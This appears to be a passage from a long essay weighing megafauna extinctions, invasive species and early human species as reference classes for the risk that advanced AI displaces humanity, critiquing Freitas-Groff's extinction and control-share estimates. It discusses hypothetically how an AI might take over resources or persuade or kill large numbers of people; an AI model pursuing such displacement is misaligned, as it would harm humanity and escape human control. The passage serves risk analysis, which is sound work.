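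There is also direct evidence that some of the animals were not short of food. Growth rings in mastodon tusks show that the animals were maturing at younger ages in the last thousand years before they vanished. Hungry elephants mature late, so this suggests a well-fed population under some other pressure. Horses died out in North America in prehistory, as did muskoxen in Eurasia, but both did well when people reintroduced them in modern times.

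### The evidence for climate

The best-known recent argument for climate as the cause of the extinctions comes from North America. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, reasoned that if humans had hunted the animals to extinction, animal numbers should have fallen as human numbers rose. They had no census of either, so they estimated both from radiocarbon dates, 521 from large animals and 938 from human sites. The more dated remains there are from a given century, the more individuals were presumably alive then. Because each date is uncertain, they generated many sequences of counts consistent with the dates and tested each against human numbers and temperatures from a Greenland ice core.

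Stewart and colleagues found no relationship between the number of people and the number of large animals from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago. They did find that the animals consistently declined as the world cooled. This held for separate species and regions. Most of the final declines came around or after the start of the Younger Dryas, a cold period that began abruptly about 12,900 years ago. One objection is that the same animals had survived worse cold. Stewart and colleagues reply that the Younger Dryas was an unusual combination of larger differences between summer and winter, rising carbon dioxide that may have made plants less nutritious, and vegetation that in some places changed within a century.

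Stewart and colleagues' result counts against the idea that a fast-growing population of hunters swept through the continent. It is much weaker evidence that people were harmless. A small, steady number of hunters could have reduced animal numbers for centuries without any correlation between the two populations, and Stewart and colleagues accept that a few hunters killing only certain species might have been enough. The data are also patchy, so the analysis could have missed a real relationship. Because it covers only one continent at the end of one ice age, it can't show whether the same cooling would have killed the animals if nobody had been there.

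Other evidence for climate comes from particular regions. Some North American animals, including bison, lost much of their genetic diversity before people arrived. In South America, people were present for some 3,000 years before the losses began, and by Barnosky's dates the losses started as the climate warmed. Critics of the hunting theory also point to the scarcity of kill sites. *Destructive by nature*, an essay on these extinctions, acknowledges that archaeological sites with megafauna remains are rare, and nobody has found a kill site in Australia or New Guinea. *Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, describes new American research suggesting that tools found beside bones may be a sign of scavenging rather than hunting.

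### What researchers conclude

Papers on the extinctions name humans as the main cause about as often as they name climate. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (Stewart, Peters and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024. Of these, 23% named humans as the main cause, 23% named climate and 20% named a mixture, while most of the rest named no main cause. Ecologists tended to blame humans, while geologists who study the ice ages tended to blame climate. Most of the papers by archaeologists, who study the hunters, named no main cause.

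The split by region is more informative. Almost every paper on islands blamed humans, and so did most papers that compared the whole world. Papers on Eurasia and the Arctic mostly blamed climate. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if humans were the main cause and climate made things worse in the north. In northern Eurasia and much of the Americas, people spread at about the time the climate was changing most, so it is hard to separate the two causes by studying a single region. Comparing continents can separate them, because people reached different places at different times and under different climates. For example, Africa and South America went through similar changes in climate, but South America lost four times as large a share of its genera.

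Global studies still disagree about how much climate contributed to the extinctions. *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* (2012) compared extinctions on five landmasses and found that human arrival and climate together explained them better than either did alone. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023) attributes the extinctions to humans and finds no such role for climate. The 2023 paper comes from the same research centre as the review by Svenning and colleagues, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

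Most of these species would probably still have been alive a few thousand years later if people had stayed in Africa. The evidence for this is strong for Australia, the Americas and the islands taken together, but weaker for any particular species. Researchers still disagree about how long people and animals overlapped in Australia, how much the Younger Dryas contributed in North America, and how much of the damage people did by hunting rather than by other means, such as burning vegetation. For South America, *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* still describes the evidence as inconclusive.

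### How light hunting can end a species

Small bands of people with stone-tipped spears could have exterminated the mammoth without killing a large part of the population at any one time. A population dies out if it keeps losing animals even slightly faster than it replaces them, and large animals reproduce very slowly. An elephant carries a single calf for nearly two years and then waits several more before having another.

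Suppose a species can grow by at most 3% a year, and hunters kill an extra 4% of it every year. The population shrinks by about 1% a year. If it starts with *N*₀ animals, roughly *N*₀*e*^(−0.01*t*) are left after *t* years, and only one is left when *t* = ln(*N*₀)/0.01. For 10,000 animals, that takes about 920 years. These rates are illustrative, but the result doesn't depend on hunters being numerous or skilled.

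Now suppose the same hunters also kill 4% a year of a smaller species that can grow by 30% a year. Its numbers fall at first, but this leaves more food for each survivor, and the decline slows until births again match deaths. The population settles at 1 − 0.04/0.30 of its original size, or about 87%, according to the growth equation given earlier for Neanderthals, but without a competitor. The hunters can keep hunting it indefinitely. The slow breeder dies out because even its fastest growth cannot make up for the hunting. If the hunters had killed only 2% of it each year, it would have settled at a third of its original number.

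Early hunters ate deer, fish, small game and plants as well as mammoths, so their numbers did not depend on mammoths, and they could keep killing any they met even as the animals became scarce. A predator that lived only on mammoths would have starved before it killed the last one. Critics sometimes cite this varied diet as evidence that early hunters did not specialize in large animals. It may well be, but hunters could wipe out a rare species without specializing in it.

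The same example helps explain why kill sites are rare. Over those nine centuries, the hunters kill about 40,000 animals, an average of 43 a year. If archaeologists find the remains of one kill in ten thousand, they will find four. The rarity of kill sites is therefore poor evidence against hunting, but it also makes the theory hard to confirm by excavation alone.

A real population would probably die out sooner than the formula implies, because it would face the same dangers of small numbers as the Neanderthals did. Brook (2008) emphasizes that these dangers become the main threat as a species nears extinction. Barnosky also cites computer simulations of the first Clovis hunters in North America, in which hunting alone wiped out many of the large species.

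### Why Africa lost less, and which species survived

Africa did not lose the most large animals, although people have lived there longest, which suggests that capable hunters alone were not enough to exterminate them. Svenning and colleagues give several possible reasons. One is that African animals may have had time to adapt, because they lived alongside hominins for millions of years while those hominins slowly became better hunters. In Australia and the Americas, the first hunters the animals met were already fully equipped. Nobody knows exactly how African animals might have adapted, but present-day animals under heavy hunting tend to become smaller and breed more.

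Africa may also have lost its most vulnerable species earlier. The largest tortoises, which are slow and easy to catch, disappeared there first, then in mainland Eurasia, and only much later in Australia and the Americas. If so, the animals now living in Africa are the ones that could cope with people, and the low figure in the table partly reflects how late the count begins. Researchers disagree about whether hominins caused those older losses. SciTechDaily's *Africa’s Giant Herbivores Were Disappearing Millions of Years Before Humans* (2026), a release from the Spanish National Research Council, places the start of the decline before humans could hunt the animals. Disease may also help explain the low figure, because parasites that had evolved alongside people were most common where people had lived longest, and may have kept human numbers down.

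If African animals survived because they had time to adapt to humans, then an AI whose abilities grow slowly is less dangerous than one that arrives with them fully developed. If the vulnerable African species had instead died out before the extinction count began, slow growth is much less reassuring. The evidence doesn't yet settle which explanation mattered more.

Elsewhere, the species that survived tended to breed quickly or to live where people seldom went. Barnosky cites work showing that the main survivors preferred the habitats farthest from humans. Intelligence and strength seem to have helped little, since elephants and their relatives suffered some of the heaviest losses and large predators died out too. A few species, such as the aurochs, survive only as livestock. Svenning and colleagues describe a study that estimated the past population sizes of 139 surviving species of large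 mammals from the variety in their DNA. More than 90% had declined severely, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago.

### Extinction without intent

Hunters meant to kill individual animals, but this account doesn't require that they wanted to wipe out a species, and they would have been better off if it had survived. Many other species died out although hardly anyone hunted them. As the big plant-eaters disappeared, so did large scavenging birds that had fed on their carcasses and dung beetles that had depended on their droppings. On Madagascar, *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (2025) finds that drying started the decline in the most arid region, but that the spread of farming and herding drove the large native animals to extinction everywhere. The farmers wanted fields and pasture. Unlike the gorilla comparison, these cases show that a newcomer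 can destroy an incumbent while pursuing something else, though in each case the newcomer did want either the incumbent itself or something it had.

The hunters may not have known what was happening, either, since nobody could count all the mammoths on a continent. At a decline of 1% a year, herds shrink by about a third over a hunter's forty working years. He might notice, but he could blame a run of dry summers or assume that the animals had moved. His grandchildren would have grown up with the smaller herds and thought them normal.

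The whole process could take a century or two on a single island, but it took much longer on the continents. Martin's original theory of a rapid sweep through the Americas, which he called a blitzkrieg, no longer fits the evidence, because South American kill sites span about 10,000 years and some species lasted well beyond the end of the ice age. Long coexistence with humans therefore did not prove that a species was safe. In the worked example, someone who checked 500 years after the hunters arrived would have found about 66 animals alive and could have recorded the species as a survivor.

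## What do invasive species do to the species already there?

An *invasive species* is one that people have moved outside its native range and that spreads and does harm there. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has compared AI to an invasive species. In the hominin and megafauna cases, the newcomer was nearly always *Homo sapiens*, so we can't tell from those cases how much depended on something peculiar to humans. Invasions add thousands of non-human newcomers, many of which arrived recently enough for biologists to watch. Freitas-Groff includes them in his reference classes for AI because they suddenly bring new capabilities into an ecosystem, even though they may not be more intelligent than the species already there.

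### Most arrivals come to nothing

A species has to pass through several stages before it does any damage. People first carry it somewhere new, on purpose or by accident. It then has to establish a population that survives without help and spread beyond where it arrived. Escaped parrots that live out their lives in a city park without breeding have only reached the first stage.

The best-known estimate of how many introduced species become pests is the "tens rule" of the ecologists Williamson and Brown. Under this rule, one in ten introduced species establishes itself and one in ten of those becomes a pest, or one in a hundred overall. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* traces the rule to figures for Britain. Elsewhere, introduced species often establish themselves much more frequently. More than half of bird releases in Hawaii succeeded, as did about a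 third of those in New Zealand. According to *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi*, Jeschke and Pyšek checked the rule against later data and found that it lacked empirical support. For plants and invertebrates, they proposed 25% instead of 10%. If that rate held at both steps, one in sixteen introduced species would become a pest.

Global counts come closer to the second step of the tens rule. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 37,000 established alien species and finds evidence of harm for about 3,500, just under 10%. The share ranges from 6% of plants to 22% of invertebrates, with vertebrates at 14%. These are minimum figures, because many species haven't been studied for harm and some spread only long after they arrive. *Quantifying levels of biological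 invasion* describes the tens rule as partly an artefact of how long species have had to spread. In Australia, 2,739 of 26,242 alien plants (about 10%) are considered invasive, but botanists expect another 5,907 to become weeds, which would bring the total to about a third.

The number of individuals that arrive is also an important determinant of an invasion's success, according to *Invaders on the Wing*, a review of a book on bird invasions. A handful of founders face the same dangers of small numbers as the last Neanderthals did. Williamson and Brown treated organisms released to control weeds as an exception to their rule, because people choose them for the job and release them in bulk, and 61% of them become established. AI systems are more like these organisms than like a stray seed, because companies run them in large numbers and pay to keep them going. The high failure rate of ordinary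 introductions therefore offers little reassurance.

The weed-control agents have a fairly good safety record. *What Magnitude* reports that 8.4% of them harmed non-target plants, and 0.8% did enough harm to affect a plant's population. But people have also released generalist predators on purpose. From the 1950s to the 1970s, they brought the rosy predator snail to many Pacific islands to eat another introduced snail, and it ate the native snails as well. The full assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity for which Roy and colleagues wrote their summary, cites a re-evaluation that attributes at least 134 extinctions to this snail.

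### Counting only the successful invaders

The share of introduced species that cause extinctions depends on which species are counted. Suppose ships carry 1,000 foreign species to an archipelago. A hundred establish themselves, ten of those do noticeable harm, and one of the ten drives a native bird species extinct. Then 10% of the harmful species caused an extinction, compared with 1% of the established species and 0.1% of all the species that arrived. The highest figure comes from the list that is easiest to compile, because people study pests and publish on them.

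She can't correct the error simply by counting every arrival, because, as *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* points out, in most cases nobody knows about the introductions that failed. A beetle that crawled out of a crate and died left no record. The early groups of *H. sapiens* that died out in the Levant and at Ranis would also be missing from the count if archaeologists hadn't happened to find their bones.

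Which species to count when estimating the rate of harm depends on the forecast's assumptions. The second species argument assumes that a population of capable AI agents already exists and acts in the world, so established species are the closest equivalent. Counting only harmful species would assume the harm that the forecast is meant to estimate, while counting all arrivals would lower the rate by including seeds that never sprouted.

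### How many extinctions invaders have caused

Roy and colleagues report that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only cause of 16%. In most of the extinctions they contributed to, the species also faced other threats. For example, people might hunt a species or clear its habitat for farming while invasive rats ate its eggs. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to what a newcomer can do by itself.

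The 60% also looks too high as a share of all extinctions. It rests on the Red List, the register of threatened and extinct species kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature. The IPBES chapter counts 327 species there whose extinction was caused at least partly by invaders, and 186 for which invaders were a significant cause. Since 186 is 57% of 327, the 60% is probably the share of invader-related extinctions in which invaders were a significant cause. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* lists invaders as one cause of extinction for 261 of 782 extinct animals and 39 of 153 plants, about a third overall. If the two counts cover roughly the same species, invaders were a significant cause of perhaps a fifth of known extinctions.

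The share is higher among land vertebrates. *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) combined the Red List with about 1,000 other references and linked 30 species of introduced mammalian predators to the extinction or endangerment of 738 species of birds, mammals and reptiles. Of these, 87 birds, 45 mammals and 10 reptiles are extinct, which is 58% of the recent extinctions in those groups. Rodents contributed to 75 of these extinctions and cats to 63, according to Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of extinctions*, though a species can be counted in both figures.

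Figures of this kind describe what caused past extinctions. A forecast requires the chance that a native species dies out after a new species arrives. Even if rats had caused every bird extinction in history, most bird species on most islands with rats could still have survived.

*Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands* (Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, 2004) compared 220 islands that had received different numbers of predators. The more kinds of predatory mammal had become established on an island after European colonization, the more likely a bird species was to have vanished from it. The association was stronger for birds found nowhere else. This is a correlation, and islands with many introduced predators may also have had more settlers cutting down the forest. But settlers also brought plant-eating mammals such as goats and rabbits, and Freitas-Groff, working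 from the same study, estimates the added risk from each introduced plant-eater at zero, so settlement by itself probably doesn't explain the pattern.

Blackburn and colleagues also found that the share of surviving bird species now under threat does not rise with the number of introduced predators. The likely reason is that the vulnerable species have already died out. Someone surveying these islands today might see birds living alongside rats and underestimate the harm the rats have done. People may make the same mistake when they look at Africa's surviving large mammals.

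### Predators, diseases and competitors

Competition accounts for 24% of the documented harm that invaders do to native species, predation for 18%, and changes to soil, water and other ecosystem properties for 27%, according to Roy and colleagues. However, *Scientists' warning* concludes that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to exterminate a native species, and *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* names predation as the main way invaders have wiped out birds.

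Competition rarely drives a species extinct, as island plants show. In 2003 the ecologist Mark Davis argued that competition from introduced species was much less likely than predation to cause extinctions. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reported in 2008 that oceanic islands had about as many naturalized foreign plant species as native ones. Few natives had disappeared, so the number of plant species on a typical island had roughly doubled.

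It may be too early to call this coexistence. The record is good evidence that competition is slow, but much weaker evidence that it is harmless. Sax and Gaines themselves raised the possibility of an extinction debt, meaning that some native plants are already declining toward extinction but have not yet died out. This is plausible because, in the growth equations used earlier for Neanderthals, even a strong competitor took thousands of years to displace its rival, and most introduced island plants have had only a few centuries. IPBES also notes that many invasive plants with no recorded local extinctions still make native species scarcer.

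The brown tree snake shows how quickly an introduced predator can wipe out native species. It reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably hidden in military cargo. The island's forest birds had evolved without anything like it, and they vanished as it spread across the island over the next few decades. Biologists at first suspected disease or pesticides. By the time they identified the snake as the cause, most of the native forest birds were gone or nearly gone. The Guam flycatcher is extinct, and the Guam kingfisher survived only because zoos took in some of the last ones.

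Like the mammoth hunters, the snake had other food, so it did not starve when the birds ran out. It also ate lizards, which stayed plentiful.

Disease can be just as destructive. In Hawaii, rooting pigs alter the forest in ways that let introduced mosquitoes spread, and the mosquitoes carry malaria and pox to native birds. A chytrid fungus that people have carried around the world infects the skin of amphibians and has wiped out several species of harlequin toad in the mountains of Central America.

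Grey squirrels in Britain, a familiar example of one species outcompeting another, harm native red squirrels through both competition and disease. Landowners began releasing greys from North America in the 1870s, and they now outnumber reds by more than ten to one. The two species eat much the same food, but greys digest acorns better and live at higher densities in broadleaved woods. Greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that seldom makes them ill but kills most of the reds that catch it. Red squirrels disappear much faster where greys carry the virus.

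So even this standard case of competition is partly a case of disease. Greys have displaced red squirrels from most of England and Wales but haven't driven them extinct. Reds survive in Scotland, in parts of northern England and on a few islands, often in conifer forests where greys have less of an advantage. They are still common across much of Europe and Asia.

### Islands and defenses

Hardly anyone would attribute these invasions to intelligence. Cats may be cleverer than the birds they catch, but tree snakes probably aren't cleverer than their prey, and a fungus has no brain. These newcomers had some ability that the resident species had never encountered and could not defend against. This supports the second species argument in one way, because it means a newcomer can do great harm without being better at everything, or clever at all. But it also makes invasions poor evidence for the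 specific claim that superior intelligence leads to displacement.

The losses are also concentrated on islands. Islands make up 5.3% of the world's land but have had 75% of the known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500, according to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*. IPBES considers invaders a significant cause of 186 extinctions, 90% of which were on islands. New Zealand has lost 40–50% of its native bird species since people arrived, and *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals* attributes over half of those losses to introduced predators. On most continents, such predators threaten comparatively few species, according to The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*.

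Australia is the exception among the continents. At least 40 of its mammal species have died out since European colonization began in 1788, and researchers still argue about the cause. Wallach and Lundgren argued in 2025 that there was no compelling evidence that cats and foxes were primary causes. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* rejects their analysis and conclusion, and strongly implicates the two predators in most of the losses. This dispute over a well-studied continent is a reason for some caution about the older entries on the Red List. IPBES acknowledges that clear information on extinctions before the 1950s is scarce and that the causes listed rest partly on expert opinion.

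IPBES says island species are so vulnerable because they live in small areas, have small populations, and have faced little pressure from native predators. As a result, many island birds had no fear of rats or cats. Newcomers can do badly where residents have defenses. Introduced birds, for instance, fail more often on islands that already have many kinds of predatory mammal. The same newcomer can also do great harm in one place and little in another. The sea walnut, a jellyfish-like animal, helped cause the collapse of the Black Sea's anchovies by eating their food, but did nothing comparable in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

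Invasions are sometimes reversible. Roy and colleagues report that 88% of eradication attempts on 998 islands over the past century succeeded. But people carried out those eradications to protect native birds, and if AI systems displaced humans, there would be no third party to remove the AI systems.

Like continental species, humans lack two of the three traits that make island species vulnerable, since there are more than eight billion of them and they live almost everywhere. In the third they are more like the birds of Guam, because no living human has dealt with a more capable species. Large numbers and a wide range protected continental animals partly because a rat that came ashore in one port could not reach every population at once. Numbers and range would protect people less well against software that runs on the same networks in every country.

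## What rate of extinction do these cases give?

Past arrivals of capable species give a chance of extinction between about 0.04% and 67%, depending on which newcomers one counts. These are the lowest and highest figures above zero that Freitas-Groff assembled in 2023, in what seems to be the most detailed attempt to quantify the comparison with species. His paper won a second prize in a contest that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran to find considerations that might change its views on AI risk. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautions that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and wants readers to adjust the results by their own judgement.

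### The choice of denominator

The calculation starts with four estimates of the share of species or genera that humans have wiped out or may soon wipe out. Freitas-Groff wants to know what newly capable species do in general, so he also counts the other great apes. They too have large frontal lobes and use tools, and as far as he knows none of them has driven another species extinct. He therefore divides the human figures by eight, the number of living great ape species, to get the average share lost per great ape species. He then repeats the division with 450, his count of primate species. For figures about genera, he divides by four and by seventy-two instead.

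| Share lost | Humans alone | Average per great ape species or genus | Average per primate species or genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34.1% | 4.26% | 0.08% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 15.9% | 1.99% | 0.04% |

He also divides the projection for all mammals by the numbers of genera, which gives two more figures, 3.99% and 0.22%. The last three figures come from invasive mammals. From Blackburn's study of island birds, he estimates that each introduced predator raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and each introduced plant-eater by zero. He attributes about 0.3% of eventual species extinctions to a typical invasive mammal.

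The estimated extinction rate depends far more on the choice of denominator than on the fossil evidence. Among the figures for humans alone, the highest is about four times the lowest. The figures for humans and the average primate differ by a factor of 72 for genera and 450 for species. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if palaeontologists settled every dispute about the megafauna.

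The chance that a randomly chosen incumbent species dies out is *q* × *s*, where *q* is the chance that a newcomer causes widespread extinctions and *s* is the share of species that die out if it does. For megafauna species, *s* is 50% whichever species we compare AI with, but *q* varies. It is 1 if AI belongs with humans, 1/8 if AI could equally well resemble any great ape, and 1/450 if it could equally well resemble any primate.

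There is a case for including the apes. Freitas-Groff cites Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. A forecaster who counts only humans has picked the one intelligent species known to have done great damage, which is the same mistake as counting only the introduced species that became pests.

But the second species argument concerns a population more capable than the most capable one already there, and gorillas were never in that position. Including them tells us what a fairly intelligent animal tends to do, while someone who already accepts that AI will surpass humans is asking what a population more capable than all others tends to do. The case for 450 is even weaker. Freitas-Groff concedes that some primates are much less intelligent than the apes, but keeps the number because he expects whales and other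 intelligent animals outside the primates to make up for them.

He also counts only living species, to leave out very short-lived ones. This removes every extinct hominin from the denominator, including the closest relatives of humans, the one species that did the damage. Adding the other seventeen or so species of *Homo* to the eight great apes would have lowered the 6.25% to 2%.

### From natural history to computing time

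The figures in the table give a newcomer's total effect over a very long period. The megafauna losses that Freitas-Groff counts run from about 40,000 to 4,000 years ago, but he wants a forecast for the first ten or fifty years of superhuman AI. So he has to decide how many years of natural history to treat as equivalent to one year of AI.

AI may change the world no faster than a biological species does. Fifty years is a tiny fraction of the time people took to spread across the continents, so on this assumption he multiplies every human-based figure by zero. For invasive mammals, he assumes that extinctions occurred at a steady rate over 200 years, which would put roughly a quarter of them in the first fifty years.

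The alternative is to measure time by computation. He estimates how many computations all human brains together performed up to the megafauna extinctions and, for modern extinctions, from 1500 to 2022. He takes his estimate for a single brain and his forecast of AI's computing power from Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report, which forecasts AI progress by comparing computers with brains. He then calculates the chance that AI will perform as much computation as those brains did. Within ten years of AI's arrival, that chance is 24.7% for the megafauna and about 22% for modern extinctions, and he treats it as certain within fifty years. Multiplying the megafauna chances by the 50% loss of megafauna species gives about 12% for AI's first decade and 50% for its first fifty years.

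The amount of computation a newcomer does is a doubtful guide to how fast it does harm. In the earlier example of the mammoth hunters, the herds took nine centuries to disappear because kills only slightly outnumbered births. Cleverer hunters who killed at the same rate would have taken just as long. The brown tree snake emptied Guam's forests of birds in a few decades, though it thinks very little. Freitas-Groff still gives some weight to the slower assumption because even a superhuman AI might need time to persuade or kill large numbers of people.

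### Two kinds of average

To combine the figures, Freitas-Groff starts with equal weights, reduces them where two figures largely repeat each other, and occasionally follows his intuition. In his summary, the chance of extinction within fifty years is 6.69% by the arithmetic mean and 0.524% by the geometric mean, a nearly thirteenfold difference from the same evidence.

He takes the geometric mean of the *odds*, which for a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). To combine *n* estimates, he multiplies their odds, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability. The three figures for megafauna species are 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%, or odds of 1 to 1, 1 to 15 and about 1 to 900. Their product is about 1 to 13,500, and its cube root is about 1 to 24, which is a probability of 4%. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of the same three figures is about 19%.

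The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest figure, and would barely change if the 0.11% were zero. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so halving the smallest odds lowers it as much as halving the largest. The two averages will therefore be very different for a set of figures that ranges from 67% to 0.04%.

The figure for introduced plant-eaters is zero, which would make the geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff therefore replaces that figure with the next-lowest one, a practice called winsorizing. The geometric mean is surprisingly sensitive to the replacement value. With equal weights on all seventeen figures, and before any adjustment for time, it is about 1.8%. Replacing the zero with one in a billion instead would lower it to about 0.9%, although nobody could tell the two replacement values apart by studying island birds. The arithmetic mean is 11.9% in both cases.

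Forecasters disagree about which rule to use in general for combining probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues for the arithmetic mean of the probabilities over the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds. If one expert gives a probability of 1% and another 10%, the arithmetic rule yields 5.5% and the geometric rule 3.2%. The essay's main objection to the geometric rule is that the probabilities it yields may not sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric rule then gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

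In replies to the essay, defenders of the geometric rule point out that it has done better on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting website. One of them ran a simulation in which forecasters looked at the same developing situation at different times. The geometric rule did better there because the forecasters with the most extreme views tended to have the latest information.

That defence doesn't carry over to the species figures. The 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% are the same megafauna figure divided by three different numbers, each based on a different assumption about what AI resembles. Three forecasters might disagree because they know different things, but nobody had better information behind the 0.11%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the arithmetic mean when one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which, as is the case here. Someone who gives a 20%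 chance that humans are the right comparison, and 40% each to the average ape and the average primate, would then get 0.2 × 50% + 0.4 × 6.25% + 0.4 × 0.11%, or about 12.5%.

So 6.69% is the better summary of these figures, but it depends heavily on how much weight the human case gets. In the example, moving ten percentage points of weight from primates to humans raises the estimate by five percentage points.

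The paper also contains two versions of each average. The summary has 6.69% and 0.524%, while the detailed section on species has 8.24% and 0.907%, and Freitas-Groff does not explain the difference. The averages for a newcomer's whole lifetime differ in the same way, with arithmetic means of 8.91% and 11.0%. In both versions, the fifty-year arithmetic mean is three-quarters of the lifetime one, so the mismatch probably arose before he adjusted for time, perhaps because he changed some weights and updated only one part of the paper. The mismatch is small compared with the gap between the two kinds of average.

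### Extinction and share of control

Freitas-Groff separately estimates how much of the available resources a capable newcomer takes. His figures for humans include the half of the world's land that people use, the 4% of animal biomass made up of people and their domesticated animals, and the 69% average decline in wildlife populations since 1970. A few figures are 100% because he extrapolates the growth in land use until people use all the land. He then applies the same divisors for apes and primates and treats the result as the share of the future's value that AI would determine.

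Over fifty years, the arithmetic mean is 5.99% for resources and 6.69% for extinction. These figures are inconsistent, because an AI that wiped out humanity would presumably end up with whatever humans had controlled. A 6.69% chance of extinction would then add 6.69 points to AI's expected share, even before counting futures in which people survive with less.

The odd result seems to come from the adjustment for time. For resources, Freitas-Groff gives equal weight to the slow and fast assumptions, which halves the lifetime average of 12.0%. The extinction average falls by only a quarter, although he describes the approach as the same. If he had reduced both by the same proportion, the average for resources would have been higher than the one for extinction.

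His geometric mean for resources, 0.0141%, appears to come from a spreadsheet error. The smallest lifetime share he reports is 1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰. He would get exactly that number by starting with the smallest human figure, the 0.016% of all living matter that consists of people and their domesticated animals, and dividing it by 8, 450, 4 and 72 in turn. Each divisor reflects a different definition of the class, so only one should apply at a time. His smallest ten-year share, by contrast, fits a single division by 450. With one divisor at a time and equal weights, the lifetime geometric mean would be a little over 1% instead of 0.028%.

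He still expects AI's share of control to be well above the chance of extinction, mostly because of his other reference classes. Governments and companies hold a large share of the world's resources, automation already accounts for part of the economy, and some major inventions have transformed societies, all without killing off humanity. Across all his classes, the averages are roughly 16–26% for control and 0.03–4% for extinction.

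The 16–26% is not a forecast of human marginalization. An expected share of 20% could mean that AI systems will certainly run a fifth of the world's affairs, or that there is a one-in-five chance they will run everything. Only the second would threaten people's control over their own future. Even if AI systems control resources, people might still decide what the systems do with them. When a reader asked him about this, he gave a rough guess that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future.

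### A rate from other human species

Another reader asked why the calculation left out other human species. The reader suggested that humans facing AI are more like Neanderthals facing *Homo sapiens* than like mammoths facing hunters, because the niches are closer and the two sides are more likely to compete for resources. In reply, he broadly agreed but thought the actual rate was very unclear. From what he had read, climate change had caused most of the extinctions within *Homo*, and he did not want to count populations that had disappeared through interbreeding. That left the Neanderthals and possibly *H. floresiensis*, for which he found the evidence thin, so he estimated perhaps one species in about eighteen, or 5.6%. Because this was close to his averages for species in general, he gave the species class more weight but did not add a separate figure for hominins.

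The extinction rate should exclude many of the eighteen species, because they died out long before *H. sapiens* spread across the world, so it had no opportunity to displace them. Counting them in the denominator makes the rate too low.

A better denominator is the number of species that *H. sapiens* could have displaced. If there were five, and *H. sapiens* displaced only the Neanderthals, the rate is 20%. If we count only the two species that *H. sapiens* certainly met, the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, the rate is 50%, or 100% if *H. sapiens* displaced the Denisovans too. Someone who thinks the Neanderthals would have died out anyway might put the rate at zero.

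Counting arrivals instead of species gives a different rate. The early groups of *H. sapiens* in the Levant and the later group at Ranis both died out while Neanderthals survived. If the Levant groups, the Ranis group and the final wave count as three arrivals, only one in three displaced the Neanderthals.

With so few cases, he was right not to put much trust in any single rate. But leaving hominins out was not neutral, because he justified it by saying they seemed similar to the other species, and that similarity depended on the count of eighteen. On the more relevant counts, the rate could easily be several times his average. That matters to anyone who agrees with the reader that hominins are the closest cases to our own.

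### One newcomer and an unusual incumbent

Fourteen of the seventeen extinction figures are for humans, either taken directly or calculated by division. If all seventeen are weighted equally, these fourteen account for more than 99% of the arithmetic mean. The three figures for invasive mammals average only 0.3%, and they are not entirely independent of the human figures, because people carried the mammals to the islands.

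The many extinctions that humans caused are therefore not many independent tests of what newcomers do. If one burglar breaks into fifty houses on a street, the police learn a lot about that burglar and the locks, but little about how often a new neighbour turns out to be a burglar. Similarly, the loss of the moas and the giant marsupials is strong evidence of how large animals fare against people, but much weaker evidence about the next capable newcomer.

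Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of cases and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0.5, a hundred species that faced the same newcomer count as about two independent cases. A thousand would count as no more than two, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/*ρ*. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but with any substantial correlation, more species that faced the same newcomer add very little information.

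Laplace's rule shows that one harmful newcomer is weak evidence about the next. In its general form, the rule gives a chance of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next case will be harmful after *k* harmful cases out of *n*. If humans are the only member of the class, the chance that the next newcomer causes widespread extinctions is two-thirds. If the class is the eight great ape species, with humans as the only harmful case, the chance is 20%, and for 450 primate species it is about 0.4%. Multiplying by the 50% share of megafauna species lost gives expected losses of 33%, 10% and 0.2%. The highest figure is less extreme than Freitas-Groff's highest, but the choice of class still changes the answer about 150-fold.

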